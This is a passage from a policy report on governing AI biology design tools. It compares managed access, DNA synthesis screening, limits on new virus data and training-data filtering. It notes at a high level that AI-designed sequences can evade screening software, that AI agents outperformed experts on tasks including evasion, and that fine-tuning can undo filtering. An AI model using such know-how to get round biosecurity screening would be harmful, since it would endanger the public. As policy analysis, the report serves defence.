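Managed access doesn't help much against some of the people it is meant to stop. A government weapons programme can build its own tools, an insider at a respected institute would pass the checks, and a lone amateur would probably fail in the laboratory even with an excellent design. Managed access is most likely to stop small groups that have laboratory skills but no institution to vouch for them and no easy way to train a model. Such groups may be rare, but a ready-made tool would make the biggest difference to them.

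Managed access can't undo the release of the eight Red tools that are already fully open. The other five may be partly open, since most of the 57 tools have at least one open component. A new tool adds danger only if it can do something harmful that open tools can't, or does a harmful task much better than they do. A laboratory should therefore compare its tool with the open alternatives before paying for years of hosting. If an open tool is just as good at the dangerous task, restricting the new one mostly inconveniences honest users.

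Someone can also make a new equivalent of a restricted tool, as the developers of OpenFold did, and the original restrictions can then stop working even if nobody has bad intentions. *ReproBAIT* (2026), the paper on the AISI test mentioned at the start, concludes that withholding a tool's code doesn't by itself guarantee control over its capabilities, because AI coding agents can reconstruct some of them from public descriptions.

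A restriction that lasts only a year or two can still be useful. Microsoft's delay in publishing its work on disguised toxins gave DNA companies time to update their software. A laboratory could restrict a new tool for the same reason and release it once other defences had caught up. That would also limit the hosting bill, and the tool might become public before the student who built it leaves.

### Controls that other people pay for

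Academic developers wouldn't have to do most of the work if society relied more on other safeguards.

| Control | Who does most of the work | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Developers or a shared host | Tools whose weights aren't already public | Open equivalents, rebuilt tools, approved users with bad intentions |
| DNA synthesis screening | DNA companies | Designs from any tool, if the user orders DNA | Sequences the software doesn't recognise, suppliers that don't screen |
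| Limits on new virus data | Data repositories and virologists | Future tools that need the data | Tools trained on data that are already public or privately held |
| Filtering training data | Developers, mostly once | Open and closed tools | Users who fine-tune the model on the missing data |

DNA screening applies wherever a design came from, so it covers the open Red tools, rebuilt copies and tools that nobody has rated. DNA companies and their customers bear the cost, which, as described earlier, falls mostly on a small share of orders. For a laboratory whose tool is already public, better screening is more useful than managed access.

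AI can disguise dangerous sequences from screening software because the software has relied heavily on comparing orders with known hazards. Chan and colleagues describe a test in which every AI agent beat the typical human expert at tasks that included evading screening. Rivera wants the US government to develop screening standards for AI-generated sequences and fund research on predicting what a protein does from its sequence. Rivera also wants an agency or independent body to run voluntary stress tests on companies' systems.

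Screening DNA orders is one of the last chances to stop a harmful design, so Rivera recommends using it alongside earlier safeguards. Managed access makes most sense for tools whose designs could evade screening. It is much safer to rely on screening by DNA companies for tools that design ordinary enzymes.

Some measures would reduce the damage from an outbreak whatever its source. Bengio and colleagues mention reducing the spread of pathogens indoors and developing antivirals that work against many viruses. Governments would have to pay for most of this, and it would cost far more than a hosting platform. But it would also protect people from natural pandemics, so governments wouldn't have to justify the whole cost on biosecurity grounds.

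Limiting access to sensitive data would prevent some dangerous tools from being built. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of good data holds biological models back more than a shortage of computing power does. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026 by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels. According to Turner's summary in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, the restrictions would apply narrowly to new data on viruses, especially data from experiments that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, how sick it makes people or how well it evades immunity. Nearly all other biological data would stay open.

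The proposal relies on evidence that models do much worse on viruses when developers leave viral data out of training. AISI tested this kind of filtering in a second study in October 2026 and found that it was effective and selective, but that fine-tuning could undo it. Anyone can fine-tune an open model on the relevant experiments if they are public, but if they are in a restricted repository, an outsider would have to break in or repeat them. Restricting data therefore makes filtering more durable, and could let more laboratories publish their weights safely.

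Much of the burden would still fall on academics, though different ones. Virologists would have to classify their results, and colleagues would have to apply to see them. Rivera warns that rich institutions could get around the restrictions by generating their own data, while poorer ones couldn't. In an outbreak, the restrictions could also slow researchers who urgently need to know how a new virus behaves. Turner says Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

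The burden on tool developers should be small because few of them need this sort of data. Those who do are mostly building level 4 tools, and they would already have to work in a secure system with vetted users. If the finished model stayed in that system, the data host could also take over most of the work of managing access to it.
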